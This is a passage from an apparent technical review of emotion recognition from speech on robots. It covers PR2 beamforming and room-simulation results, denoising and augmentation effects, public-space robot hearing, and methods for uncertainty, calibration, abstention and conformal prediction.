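On the still robot, MVDR raised the SNR to 9.4 dB, about 1 dB more than delay-and-sum. The hand-crafted network scored slightly higher with MVDR (0.247) than with delay-and-sum (0.229). But wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.398 with delay-and-sum and 0.343 with MVDR, which was no better than without beamforming.

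### Training on the robot's own room

The researchers then changed the training data. They measured the room's impulse responses, which describe its echoes, by playing a tone that swept from 64 to 8,000 hertz, recording it with the Kinect and comparing the recording with the original sweep. They did this with the robot in three positions and its head at 21 angles, five degrees apart, which gave 63 responses for each combination of microphone and loudspeaker position. There was one loudspeaker for speech and two for noise, so each microphone had 189 responses.

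Every training clip went through the following steps:

- Convolve the clean speech with one of the 63 speech responses.
- Convolve recorded background noise with the responses of the two noise loudspeakers, for the same robot position and head angle.
- Add recorded noise from the PR2 itself, at a level within 5 dB of the background noise.
- Mix speech and noise at an SNR between 10 and 20 dB.
- Apply the same beamformer that the robot would use.

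These copies replaced the original clips, so the number of training utterances stayed the same. The table gives the mean CCC on the robot's recordings. The two networks had scored 0.416 and 0.541 on clean speech.

| Training speech | Beamformer | Hand-crafted, still | Hand-crafted, moving | wav2vec 2.0, still | wav2vec 2.0, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.109 | 0.107 | 0.348 | 0.350 |
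| Original | Delay-and-sum | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.398 | 0.377 |
| Original | MVDR | 0.247 | 0.225 | 0.343 | 0.359 |
| Simulated room | Delay-and-sum | 0.272 | 0.311 | 0.445 | 0.435 |
| Simulated room | MVDR | 0.293 | 0.301 | 0.403 | 0.415 |

With the robot still, delay-and-sum alone restored about a quarter of what wav2vec 2.0 had lost, and delay-and-sum with simulated-room training restored half. The average hides a large difference between the three scores:

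| wav2vec 2.0, robot still | Arousal | Dominance | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 0.606 | 0.500 | 0.518 |
| Robot, no beamformer | 0.435 | 0.367 | 0.242 |
| Robot, delay-and-sum | 0.471 | 0.409 | 0.313 |
| Robot, delay-and-sum and simulated-room training | 0.556 | 0.458 | 0.320 |

Beamforming and simulated-room training together restored 71% of the loss in arousal but only 28% of the loss in valence. Nearly all the valence gain came from beamforming. Simulated-room training added 0.007 with the robot still and 0.002 with it moving, and with MVDR it slightly lowered the valence score. Grágeda and colleagues attribute the large fall in valence to lost words, citing a similar robot test in which speech recognition also worsened. This would also explain the small recovery, because training can't restore words masked by noise.

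Grágeda and colleagues suggest that MVDR introduces distortions absent from wav2vec 2.0's pre-training data, but the comparison of beamformers also casts doubt on this explanation. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, fine-tuning on MVDR-processed speech should remove it. They did fine-tune on such speech, yet in a test on simulated recordings with the same processing, MVDR still scored 0.373, compared with 0.434 for delay-and-sum. It seems more likely that MVDR removes or blurs some of the emotional information, at least with noise estimates of this quality.

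### Why movement made little difference

The robot drove between 1 and 3 metres from the speech loudspeaker at 0.45 metres per second, while its head swung 50 degrees to each side. The scores hardly changed, which surprised the researchers because movement had harmed speech recognition in their earlier work.

They suggest averaging as an explanation. A speech recogniser searches for words frame by frame, so a bad stretch can cause errors in what follows, whereas an emotion recogniser pools over the whole utterance. Utterances lasted 5.5 seconds on average, while the robot took about nine seconds to drive back and forth and its head took about seven seconds to swing from side to side and back, so many utterances included both good and bad stretches.

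The geometry may also have helped. Moving one metre closer makes the direct speech 6 dB stronger but the noise from the side loudspeakers only about 3 dB stronger, while moving one metre further away weakens both by about 3 dB. The SNR therefore improved more often than it worsened along the path, and its average was slightly higher than when the robot stood still (5.7 against 5.5 dB). A robot that drives into the next room and stays there would not benefit in this way.

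The beamformer also had the exact direction of the sound, because the researchers supplied the robot's head angle at every moment and the loudspeaker never moved. A robot in a home has to locate the person speaking with its camera or microphones, and an error of several degrees would aim the beam at the wrong place.

### A higher SNR without a matching gain

In 2024 the same group replaced the conventional beamformers with neural networks. García, Mahu and colleagues, in *Speech emotion recognition with deep learning beamforming*, tested two designs on the still robot's recordings. In SA-MVDR, networks estimate the speech and the noise from moment to moment and then calculate the MVDR weights. In SA-RNN, a recurrent network with attention layers produces the weights directly. The researchers trained both on simulated recordings from the PR2's room. They tested them only with the hand-crafted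 network:

| Speech | SNR (dB) | Mean CCC, original training | Mean CCC, simulated-room training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean clips | 14.3 | 0.416 | – |
| Robot, no beamformer | 5.5 | 0.109 | – |
| Robot, MVDR | 9.5 | 0.247 | 0.293 |
| Robot, SA-MVDR | 9.3 | 0.257 | 0.334 |
| Robot, SA-RNN | 14.4 | 0.253 | 0.329 |

SA-RNN brought the SNR back to the level of the original podcast clips, but the network trained on those clips still scored only 0.253, far below 0.416. The remaining loss must come from something that SNR doesn't measure, such as echo, the loudspeaker or distortion by the beamformer. The SNR may also overstate how much noise SA-RNN removed. If a program estimates the noise from pauses, a beamformer that silences the pauses gets a high SNR even when noise remains underneath the words.

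The recogniser matters more than the beamformer. The best score in this table, 0.334, required a neural beamformer and training data from the test room, while wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.348 on the same robot without either.

### How far the PR2 results carry

All the PR2 scores come from one room, and the room responses used in training were measured there too, with the loudspeakers in the same positions as in the test. The recogniser was therefore trained on the same echo pattern and robot noise as in the test. Grágeda and colleagues write that their findings apply to any indoor task of this kind, but results from one room can't establish that. A household robot would need either new measurements in every room or training on many different rooms in the hope that one resembles the new home. Training on the responses of one room and testing in another would show how much performance the second approach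 loses.

Simulation may have worked here because the room was familiar, whereas responses from other rooms brought no benefit in the iCub ablation. But the room responses may not be what helped the PR2, because its simulated clips always combined echo, background noise, robot noise and the beamformer, and no ablation separated their effects. On the iCub, added noise produced nearly all the improvement, and the same may be true of the PR2.

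Tuttösí and colleagues point out that the speech was also a replay, so the speakers did not raise their voices over the noise or turn away mid-sentence.

Small differences in the tables should also be interpreted cautiously. The hand-crafted network's mean CCC on clean speech was 0.477 in the 2023 study and 0.416 in the later study, which averaged ten training runs. The researchers trained wav2vec 2.0 only twice per condition. Their significance tests compare 15 parts of the test set, so they account for variation between clips but not between rooms or robots.

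### Denoising with one microphone

A robot with a single microphone can't use direction, so software has to separate speech from noise by their sound alone. A common method divides the recording into short time steps $t$ and frequency bands $f$ and estimates a mask, the share of each piece that is speech. Turcotte and Grondin (2026), in *Lend me an Ear*, define it as

$$M(t,f)=\frac{|X(t,f)|}{|X(t,f)|+|B(t,f)|}$$

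where $|X|$ is the amplitude of the speech and $|B|$ that of the noise. Multiplying each piece of the recording by its mask value keeps pieces that are mostly speech and suppresses the rest.

A perfect mask would do little harm, but a robot never has the clean speech needed to calculate one. A network has to estimate the mask instead, and it makes its worst mistakes on sounds that resemble noise, such as sighs, sobs and breathy voices, which are largely hiss. If the network gives a sigh a mask value of 0.1, the sigh comes out 20 dB quieter. The words remain intelligible, so a developer who judges the denoiser by transcripts won't notice the damage.

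Denoising can also change loudness, a main cue to arousal. Some developers score denoisers with a measure that ignores overall level, and a network trained to maximise it can make a shout and a murmur equally loud without penalty. García and colleagues avoided this by training their beamformers with a loss that penalises errors in level.

In *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, Combei tested denoising on MELD, the corpus of television dialogue. He cleaned the recordings with a network called DEMUCS, then trained and tested classifiers on features from pre-trained speech models. With features from a two-billion-parameter wav2vec model, the best weighted F-score, which gives common emotions more weight, fell from 48.9% to 46.6% after denoising. Combei suggests that DEMUCS removes faint non-verbal sounds along with the noise.

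His results with wav2vec-BERT 2.0 are an exception to the loss he describes as consistent across all the acoustic models. Denoising lowered the score for 19 of the 25 layers from which he took features, but the best layer's score rose from 48.0% to 48.8%. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so a difference of one point means little. Another possible reason for the losses is that MELD comes from a situation comedy, and a denoiser that removes audience laughter may remove a clue to the label that a robot would never have.

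Denoising didn't help a classifier that used automatic transcripts either. The classifier scored 51.7% with the original sound and 48.8% with the denoised sound. It reached 60.9% with the transcripts supplied with the corpus, so denoising could have raised the score considerably if it had made the speech easier to transcribe. Combei notes that DEMUCS was originally a tool for separating music, and a denoiser designed for speech might do better.

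Older results are mixed. *Explainable Transformer-CNN Fusion for Noise-Robust Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chakrabarty, Bishwas and Chatterjee, 2025) summarises a 2016 study in which denoising helped mainly with airport noise and babble and little with trains and cars. This matters for robots because they produce machine noise themselves. The paper also cites a 2020 study that found better emotion recognition when the denoiser had been trained on emotional speech, and a risk of destroying emotional cues when it had not. It reports that the system by Chen, Hirschberg and Tsao, which combines denoising with an SNR estimate, did well on emotion classes and valence but less well on arousal and dominance, possibly because denoising made the speech quieter.

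This is almost the reverse of the PR2 results, where simulated-room training helped arousal and dominance and left valence nearly unchanged. A robot might therefore gain from using denoised sound for the words and the original sound for loudness. This guess would need testing, particularly since denoising made Combei's transcripts less useful.

### Repairing only the damaged features

Leem, Fulford and colleagues enhance only the features that noise distorts and leave the robust ones unchanged, a compromise between cleaning everything and discarding the distorted features. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, this worked better than cleaning the whole signal. On noisy MSP-Podcast speech, it improved recognition of arousal by 17.7%, dominance by 21.2% and valence by 3.3%. On IEMOCAP, the gains were 5.1%, 7.9% and 45.2%, respectively.

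These are relative gains, which look large when the starting score is low. Leem and colleagues' earlier network had an arousal CCC of 0.278 at 10 dB, so a gain of 17.7% would add 0.05, about a sixth of what the network had lost to noise. The 45.2% gain for valence on IEMOCAP is also hard to interpret without the starting score.

Selecting or repairing single features also makes sense only when the features are separate measurements such as pitch or energy. The internal vectors of wav2vec 2.0 mix these properties together, and there is no list of which of their 1,024 numbers depend on pitch. For such models, training has to replace feature selection.

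### Training clean and noisy versions to agree

Ordinary augmentation teaches a network to give the right label to a noisy clip. A stricter method also requires the network to represent the clean clip $x$ and its noisy copy $\tilde{x}$ in the same way. With an encoder $f$, a classifier $c$ and a label $y$, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{emo}}\bigl(c(f(x)),y\bigr)+L_{\text{emo}}\bigl(c(f(\tilde{x})),y\bigr)+\lambda\,\lVert f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\rVert^2$$

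The last term is small when the two vectors are close. An encoder could minimize it by giving every clip the same vector, so the emotion losses are needed to prevent that. *Emotion-Disentangled Embedding Alignment for Noise-Robust and Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) proposes aligning such vectors to handle both noise and a change of corpus.

The kind of noise used in training matters a great deal, as the PR2 results illustrate. The hand-crafted network there was a ladder network. Training adds random noise at every layer of its encoder, and a decoder has to reconstruct the noise-free values. Its score on the robot still fell by 74%. A likely reason is that the random noise shifted each feature independently, so the encoder learned little about handling fan noise, which shifts many features in the same direction at once.

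Training can nevertheless bring some robustness without any recordings of noise. Latif, Rana and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Architecture Enhancing Robustness to Noise, Adversarial Attacks, and Cross-corpus Setting*, used mixup, which blends two training clips and their labels:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. If 70% of a blend comes from an angry clip and 30% from a sad one, the target is 70% anger and 30% sadness. The researchers blended spectrograms of IEMOCAP clips and also added copies at 90% and 110% of the original speed. They tested on clips with kitchen, park, station, traffic and cafeteria noise. The table shows UAR for four emotions in per cent:

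| Test clips | No augmentation | Mixup and speed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| 10 dB | 32.3 | 40.9 |
| 0 dB | 24.4 | 34.2 |

The unaugmented network scored 64.1% on clean speech, so augmentation restored about a quarter of the loss at each noise level. But 43.1% at 20 dB is still poor for such faint noise, and a pre-trained model would be a better starting point. Mixup might help particularly with background voices, since it blends two people's speech, but the tests didn't examine voices separately.

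No method in this group solves the problem of unfamiliar noise. Jaiswal and Mower Provost tried augmentation, denoising and both together on IEMOCAP. Some combinations helped, but performance still dropped whenever the test contained a category of noise missing from training.

### When the added sound changes the emotion

Both augmentation and agreement training assume that altering a clip doesn't change its emotion label. That assumption is safe in speech recognition, because noise doesn't change which words a person said, but an added sound can change the emotion listeners perceive.

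Background sounds and echo proved mostly harmless in Jaiswal and Mower Provost's listening test. Changes to the voice, and sounds that themselves express emotion, altered what people heard much more often:

| Alteration | Arousal changed | Valence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short filler such as "uh" | 6% of clips | 3% |
| Filler between long pauses | 10% | 6% |
| Laughter at the end | 16% | 17% |
| Crying at the end | 20% | 22% |
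| Shifted pitch, two versions | 22% and 29% | 7% and 10% |

The direction of the changes was mostly predictable. Laughter and crying both made the speaker seem more excited, but laughter raised valence while crying lowered it. Raising the pitch usually raised perceived arousal. The original emotion, the speaker's gender and the length of the clip did not significantly affect whether a clip changed.

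Some augmented clips therefore train the network on wrong labels. If a developer adds crying to a thousand clips and keeps the labels, listeners would reject the valence label on about 220 of them. Agreement training makes this worse because it forces the network to treat clips with and without the sob as the same. Shifting pitch is especially risky for arousal because the network learns to ignore the cue that listeners use.

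The same mistake distorts test scores. A recogniser that lowers its valence prediction when a sob is added agrees with human listeners but is scored as wrong against the old label, while one that doesn't respond to sobs looks more robust. Jaiswal's later thesis, *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023), divides noises into perception-altering and perception-retaining ones, and describes how including the first kind in training changes both performance and robustness results unpredictably. Tests of deliberate attacks on recognisers have the same flaw, because adding a perception-altering sound can count as a successful attack even though people would have changed their judgement too.

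For a robot, however, listeners' judgement of the whole clip isn't always the right standard. If a child cries in the next room while a parent calmly asks the robot for the time, listeners who hear only the recording may attribute the crying to the parent. The robot needs to recognise the parent's emotion, so the original label is still correct. Whether to relabel a clip therefore depends on whether the added sound is meant to come from the speaker or from someone else. It is often impossible to tell which from a single microphone, but an array can at least estimate the direction the sound came from.

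The PR2 studies simulated rooms with echo and background noise, which mostly belong to the harmless group, so the training labels are probably still valid. But no listeners rated the robot's own recordings. Having people judge valence from the Kinect audio would show whether the missing information is still audible and the network fails to use it, or it never reached the microphones.

### Robot hearing in public places

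The most recent work on robots in crowds measures how well they recognise words rather than emotion. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an android called ERICA and two small mobile robots called Teleco, which talked with visitors at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. The pavilion was loud and echoing, and about 7,300 people passed through it in six days. ERICA alone had 513 conversations.

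Both systems used a cheap circular array of four microphones and software that extracts speech from chosen directions. ERICA and her visitors sat in fixed places, so the directions never changed. On the mobile robot, a camera tracked the visitor and a program selected whichever of four listening directions covered them, updating the selection as the robot turned. This system processed speech only from people within 2 metres.

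Privacy rules prevented the researchers from collecting data at the Expo, so their only error rates come from a laboratory test with one person about a metre away. The character error rate was 7.9% with a hand-held microphone, 6.7% with the robot still or turning, and 7.2% with loud simulated noise. They mention similar results for other users. These figures suggest that the array works at close range, but they may not apply to emotion recognition. In the PR2 results, the beamformer with the highest SNR did not give the best emotion scores, and the cues to arousal differ from those that identify words.

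ERICA did respond to visitors' feelings, with phrases such as "Ah, that's great!". A language model generated these from the transcript, so they did not depend on the visitors' tone of voice.

Turcotte and Grondin mounted 16 microphones on a robot arm that finds the speaker and moves four of the microphones closer. With industrial noise at −5 dB, the speech recogniser got 17% of words wrong, compared with 35% to 39% for fixed arrays. Moving closer strengthens the direct speech relative to both noise and echo, so it could also help emotion recognition, but they measured only signal quality and word recognition. They also tested with a loudspeaker with a printed face attached, whereas a real person might well change their tone of voice when a robot arm reaches towards them.

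People in public places also interfere with the equipment. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a social robot in a church that had a separate microphone array, a common way to put the microphones closer to the user. Some visitors mistook the array for a button or a controller and tapped it or picked it up. Handling the array creates loud noise, and moving it spoils beamforming, because the delays are calculated from each microphone's position.

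At the Expo, the mobile system's most common failures occurred when visitors turned to talk to the other robot or spoke too quietly for the microphones. Quiet speech is a bigger problem for emotion recognition than for conversation in general, because sad speech is often quiet, as it was with the iCub. A robot in a crowd is therefore most likely to miss sad speakers, whose distress would be the most useful to notice.

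## Can the system tell when its prediction is unreliable?

Beamforming and training with simulated room acoustics restored only half of the performance that wav2vec 2.0 had lost on the PR2 robot. Wrong predictions will remain common, so a robot also needs to estimate which predictions are unreliable. Most recognisers output a probability with each emotion, but noise and unfamiliar voices can make that probability misleading.

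### Disputed speech and unfamiliar input

A prediction can be uncertain because the speech is ambiguous and listeners would disagree about it, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. It can also be uncertain because the clip is unlike the training data and the model has not learned enough about such speech, which they call epistemic uncertainty.

Raters often disagree about which emotion they hear. *Handling Ambiguity in Emotion* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that all raters agreed on only 16.1% of IEMOCAP utterances. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) measures how widely votes spread over nine categories in MSP-Podcast, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even spread. Five votes split 2–1–1–1 would score 0.61. The score exceeds 0.6 for 20.4% of the training clips and 33.5% of Test 2, which was assembled without selecting clips for emotion. The speech a robot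 hears isn't selected for emotion either, so more of it may be disputed than in the recogniser's training data.

Adding training data doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) cites work on facial expressions in which the uncertainty tracked disagreement among annotators and did not shrink as the data grew. Uncertainty about unfamiliar input, however, can shrink if developers add recordings of that kind of input.

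Disagreement between raters and unusable audio also call for different outputs. If raters split evenly between anger and sadness, the system should give each about 50%. If the microphone picked up only a motor, the system should give no emotion probabilities at all. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls withholding an answer "ambiguity rejection" when mistakes are likely and "novelty rejection" when the input differs greatly from the training data.

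### Why output probabilities stay high

The softmax function compares the listed emotions with one another and ignores whether the clip resembles the training data. With two emotions, the probability of the first depends only on the difference between their raw values:

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

Suppose a network computes its anger score minus its sadness score as twice the normalised loudness, and most training clips had a loudness between −1 and 1. A clip at 1 gives a difference of 2 and an anger probability of 88%. If a nearby motor raises the loudness to 3, the difference becomes 6 and the probability rises to 99.8%. The formula doesn't account for how few training clips were that loud. Noise can also lower the probability by moving a clip's loudness towards the middle of the training range.

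Training adds to the overconfidence. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct emotion. This loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1, so training continues to raise $p$ even on clips the network already classifies correctly.

*SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of cough detection, found that confidence was still high on unfamiliar sounds, only somewhat lower than on familiar ones. Confidence values for right and wrong answers also overlapped heavily.

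### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of its answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions $|B_m|$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

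Here acc is the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf is their mean confidence. An invented recogniser with 100 test clips might give:

| Confidence bin | Clips | Mean confidence | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 45% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.92 | 70% | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. The model gets 62 clips right, but its average confidence is 77%, and most of the error comes from its most confident answers.

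A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model assigned 62% confidence to its answer for every one of these clips, its ECE would be zero, but the 38 wrong answers would have the same confidence as the right ones.

### Methods for estimating uncertainty

Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities after training. It divides all raw values by one number $T$ before the softmax:

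$$p=\text{softmax}(z/T)$$

Developers choose the $T$ that gives the best calibration on labelled clips kept out of training. If the raw values for four emotions are 4, 2, 1 and 0, the top probability is 83% at $T=1$ and 58% at $T=2$, but the top emotion stays the same. *UEmo-D1* (2026), a multimodal emotion model, needed a $T$ of only 1.079, which would lower the 83% in this example to 80%.

In *COLD Fusion* (2022), temperature scaling reduced calibration error for all the emotion models compared. But the method applies the same temperature $T$ to every clip, so a value chosen on quiet recordings doesn't change when a fan starts. According to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), calibrated confidence should remain reliable on new data of the same kind, but noisy recordings are a different kind of data from quiet ones.

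An ensemble consists of several models trained from different starting points or on different samples of the data. It averages their probabilities, and their disagreement indicates epistemic doubt. If $H$ is the entropy, $p_m$ the prediction of model $m$ and $\bar p$ the average prediction, the disagreement is

$$D=H(\bar p)-\underset{m}{\text{mean}}\,H(p_m)$$

Suppose one model gives anger 90% and sadness 10%, and another gives the reverse. The average is 50% for each emotion, and $D$ is 0.37. If both models give each emotion 50%, the average is the same but $D$ is 0, because both make the same ambiguous prediction. Models trained on the same clean corpus can still make the same mistake in noise, and then $D$ stays low.

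Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of predictions from one model. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training and normally stops when the model goes into use. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same clip through the model many times, with different units missing each time. If the predictions vary a lot, the result for that clip is doubtful. The repeated runs take more computing time, and published tests on emotion use between 20 and 100 per clip.

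Evidential models need only one run. Instead of probabilities, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k\ge 0$ for each of $K$ emotions. The probabilities and a separate uncertainty $u$ follow from it:

$$\alpha_k=e_k+1,\qquad p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j\alpha_j},\qquad u=\frac{K}{\sum_j\alpha_j}$$

| Evidence for four emotions | Highest probability | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 36, 0, 0, 0 | 0.925 | 0.1 |
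| 18, 18, 0, 0 | 0.475 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The second row describes ambiguous speech and the third an unfamiliar sound. In practice, how well the network separates the two depends on training. The usual loss penalises evidence for wrong emotions, but only on training clips, so nothing forces the evidence towards zero on a sound unlike those in training. In *Hyper-opinion Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that the method also ignores evidence shared by several classes, which makes its uncertainty estimates worse on unfamiliar input.

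A prior network uses the same kind of output but can also train on examples it should reject. For an angry clip, the target values of $\alpha$ might be 101, 1, 1 and 1. For a recording of traffic, they are all 1, which means no evidence for any emotion.

Training on the distribution of raters' votes addresses only ambiguity. If $y_k$ is the share of raters who chose emotion $k$, the loss is $-\sum_k y_k\log p_k$, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the vote shares. Wu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with votes split between anger and frustration. Majority labelling gives 8–1 and 5–4 splits the same label, "angry", and usually discards a 5–5 split, although it is nearly identical to 5–4.

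*AmbER²* (2026) trains on distributions of raters' votes and matched the votes in MSP-Podcast better than its baseline, especially where disagreement was low or moderate. Zhang and colleagues approximated the spread of votes without training by asking speech language models for the emotion with five differently worded prompts and counting the answers. Neither approach prepares a model for fan noise, because the raters judged the original clips.

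### Which method noticed which problem

In *Are you sure?*, Schrüfer, Milling and colleagues (2024) compared these kinds of estimate under conditions closer to a robot's. They built their recognisers on 11 transformer layers of the robust wav2vec 2.0 and trained them on 45 hours of speech from EMO-DB, CREMA-D and MSP-Podcast, covering four emotions. They also trained one of the two prior networks on environmental sounds from the CochlScene collection.

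They tested whether uncertainty rose for emotions left out of training, for recordings that weren't emotional speech, and for EMO-DB clips with white noise at SNRs from 30 down to −10 dB. In the table, the known emotions are the four used in training, and the unseen ones are boredom, disgust and fear. Each method has its own scale, so the values are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Uncertainty, known emotions | Uncertainty, unseen emotions | Separates other sounds from speech | As white noise increases |
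|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.333 | 0.850 | Not visibly | Wrong answers become more confident |
| Dropout, 20 runs | 0.010 | 0.023 | Not visibly | Wrong answers become more confident |
| Evidential | 0.256 | 0.387 | Slightly | All answers become uncertain, too quickly |
| Prior network, speech only | 0.239 | 0.725 | Not visibly | Correct answers become less confident |
| Prior network with environmental sounds | 0.374 | 0.813 | Clearly | Correct answers become less confident |

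Every method reacted to unseen emotions, but only the prior network trained on environmental sounds clearly separated speech from the other recordings. It also assigned high uncertainty to white noise and to MUSAN, a collection it had not trained on. MUSAN contains speech as well as music and noise, so if Schrüfer and colleagues used all of it, the network may have rated some ordinary speech as highly uncertain too.

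Softmax entropy and dropout failed most harmfully in noise, because their uncertainty about wrong answers decreased as the SNR fell, until it no longer separated wrong answers from correct ones. The evidential model's uncertainty instead rose much faster than its accuracy fell, and was even higher for noisy speech than for pure white noise. The prior networks' uncertainty stayed high for wrong answers at first and rose steadily for correct ones. That rise is reasonable because more of the correct answers in heavy noise are lucky guesses.

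Detection improved without a clear loss of accuracy. The prior network with environmental sounds had a UAR about 3 to 4 points higher than the softmax model on the two acted corpora, but 5 points lower on MSP-Podcast. The noise test used only some of EMO-DB's ten actors and included no echo or robot noise, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on the PR2.

None of the methods was good at detecting disputed speech. Correlations between uncertainty and rater agreement were weak, ranging from −0.08 to −0.27, where −1 would be ideal. Schrüfer and colleagues point out that even disputed clips get a single "correct" label in training, which does little to teach the model that people disagree about them.

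Wu and colleagues tested disputed speech more directly. They trained on clips with a majority label and checked whether uncertainty was higher on clips without one. In pairs with one clip of each kind, softmax confidence gave the disputed clip the higher uncertainty 55% of the time on IEMOCAP and 58% on CREMA-D. The evidential model did so 61% and 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Adding "no agreement" as an extra class lowered accuracy on the ordinary IEMOCAP emotions from 58.2% to 44.7%.

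Their calibration results can be set beside those of Usama and Jung (2026), in *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, who used both audio and transcripts. The table shows ECE on ordinary test clips without added noise:

| Method | Wu and colleagues, IEMOCAP | Wu and colleagues, CREMA-D | Usama and Jung, IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.206 | 0.150 | 0.147 |
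| Temperature scaling | – | – | 0.078 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 0.102 | 0.065 |
| Ensemble | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.048 |
| Evidential | 0.103 | 0.057 | 0.089 |

Dropout and evidential outputs improved on plain softmax in all three columns, while the ensemble was the best method in one study and by far the worst in the other. On CREMA-D, the ensemble classified 73.1% of clips correctly but had an ECE of 0.362. Overconfidence alone can't explain that ECE, because the average confidence would have to be above 100%. Averaging models that disagree lowers the top probability, probably too far in this case.

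Whether ensembles or dropout give better-calibrated predictions can depend on the network, even in the same noise. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) tested both on heart murmur detection across four types of noise. Ensembles were better calibrated than dropout with one network (0.314 against 0.328, where lower is better) but worse with another (0.222 against 0.210). A developer therefore has to test the methods on the emotion recogniser the robot will use.

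Usama and Jung also report that their evidential system kept 71.2% accuracy under severe noise, while a standard system fell to 45.3%. But they added noise only to the audio features and left the transcripts clean. The system scored the same 71.2% with the audio removed, so it seems to have detected that the audio was useless and relied on the text. Relying on the text was the right response, but in a noisy room the transcript would be damaged too.

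The results on a new corpus are harder to trust. After training on IEMOCAP, the system scored 62.3% on Korean conversations, and over 90% on the half it was most certain about. But 71% of the Korean conversations are neutral, so if the 62.3% is plain accuracy, answering "neutral" every time would have scored higher. The same table lists a transfer from IEMOCAP to DEAP, a set of brain and body signals that contains no speech. Braindeck, the company that employs both researchers, helped fund the study.

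### Abstention: fewer answers, fewer errors

A system abstains when it withholds a prediction that it estimates to be unreliable. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs that receive a prediction and risk as the error rate among those predictions. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if more confident predictions are more often correct.

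Chow's rule gives the best threshold when the costs are known. If a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right. The system should therefore answer only if

$$p>1-c$$

If declining to answer is a fifth as bad as answering wrongly, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 80%. This rule is reliable only if the probabilities are calibrated. At that threshold, the invented recogniser above would answer 50 of its 100 clips and get 30% of those wrong, although its confidence implies 8%. That is still better than answering all 100 clips and getting 38% wrong.

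The choice of uncertainty measure matters as much as the threshold. Usama and Jung's system got 15.7% of IEMOCAP clips wrong. Suppose it withholds a fifth of its answers. The share of errors caught then gives the error rate among the rest:

| Answers withheld | Errors caught | Error rate among the other 80% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20.1% | 15.7% |
| Highest entropy | 58.3% | 8.2% |
| Most conflict between audio and text | 80.2% | 3.9% |

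The measure of conflict between audio and text was best at flagging unreliable predictions, partly because the researchers trained it to track errors. It misses clips where the audio and text are misleading in the same way, such as one where the speaker could be laughing or crying.

*Feature Selection Enhancement and Feature Space Visualization for Speech-Based Emotion Recognition* (2022) used acted speech and an older type of classifier, and reached over 90% accuracy by rejecting about half the clips.

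Abstention can also lower accuracy. In *SECURE-AI*, rejecting the half of the cough recordings with the highest dropout uncertainty lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%, because the model was more uncertain when it was right. Before using an uncertainty measure on a robot, developers should therefore plot error against coverage on labelled recordings from that robot. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) suggests comparing the plot with a flat curve for a random ranking and a curve for a perfect ranking, which removes every error first. Clean test clips can't replace the robot's recordings, since entropy separated right from wrong answers on EMO-DB at 30 dB but not in heavy noise.

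Adapting the model to unlabelled recordings can also make the uncertainty measure less reliable. DALN trains the model to make confident predictions on the target recordings, and *Towards Robust Uncertainty-Aware Speaker Modeling* (2026), a study of speaker recognition, proposes aligning the uncertainty of new recordings with that of the training data. If the new recordings are harder, this alignment could hide the difference in uncertainty that the system needs to decide when to abstain.

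### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single emotion with a set, such as "anger or happiness", and guarantees how often the set contains the correct label. Yu, Long and Tang (2025), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets*, applied it to emotion. In this method, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the correct label, not the share of clips answered. For an error rate of at most $\alpha$, it works as follows:

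- Run the trained model on $n$ labelled calibration clips and compute $s=1-p$ for each, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct emotion.
- Sort the scores and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $\hat q$.
- For a new clip, output every emotion with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.

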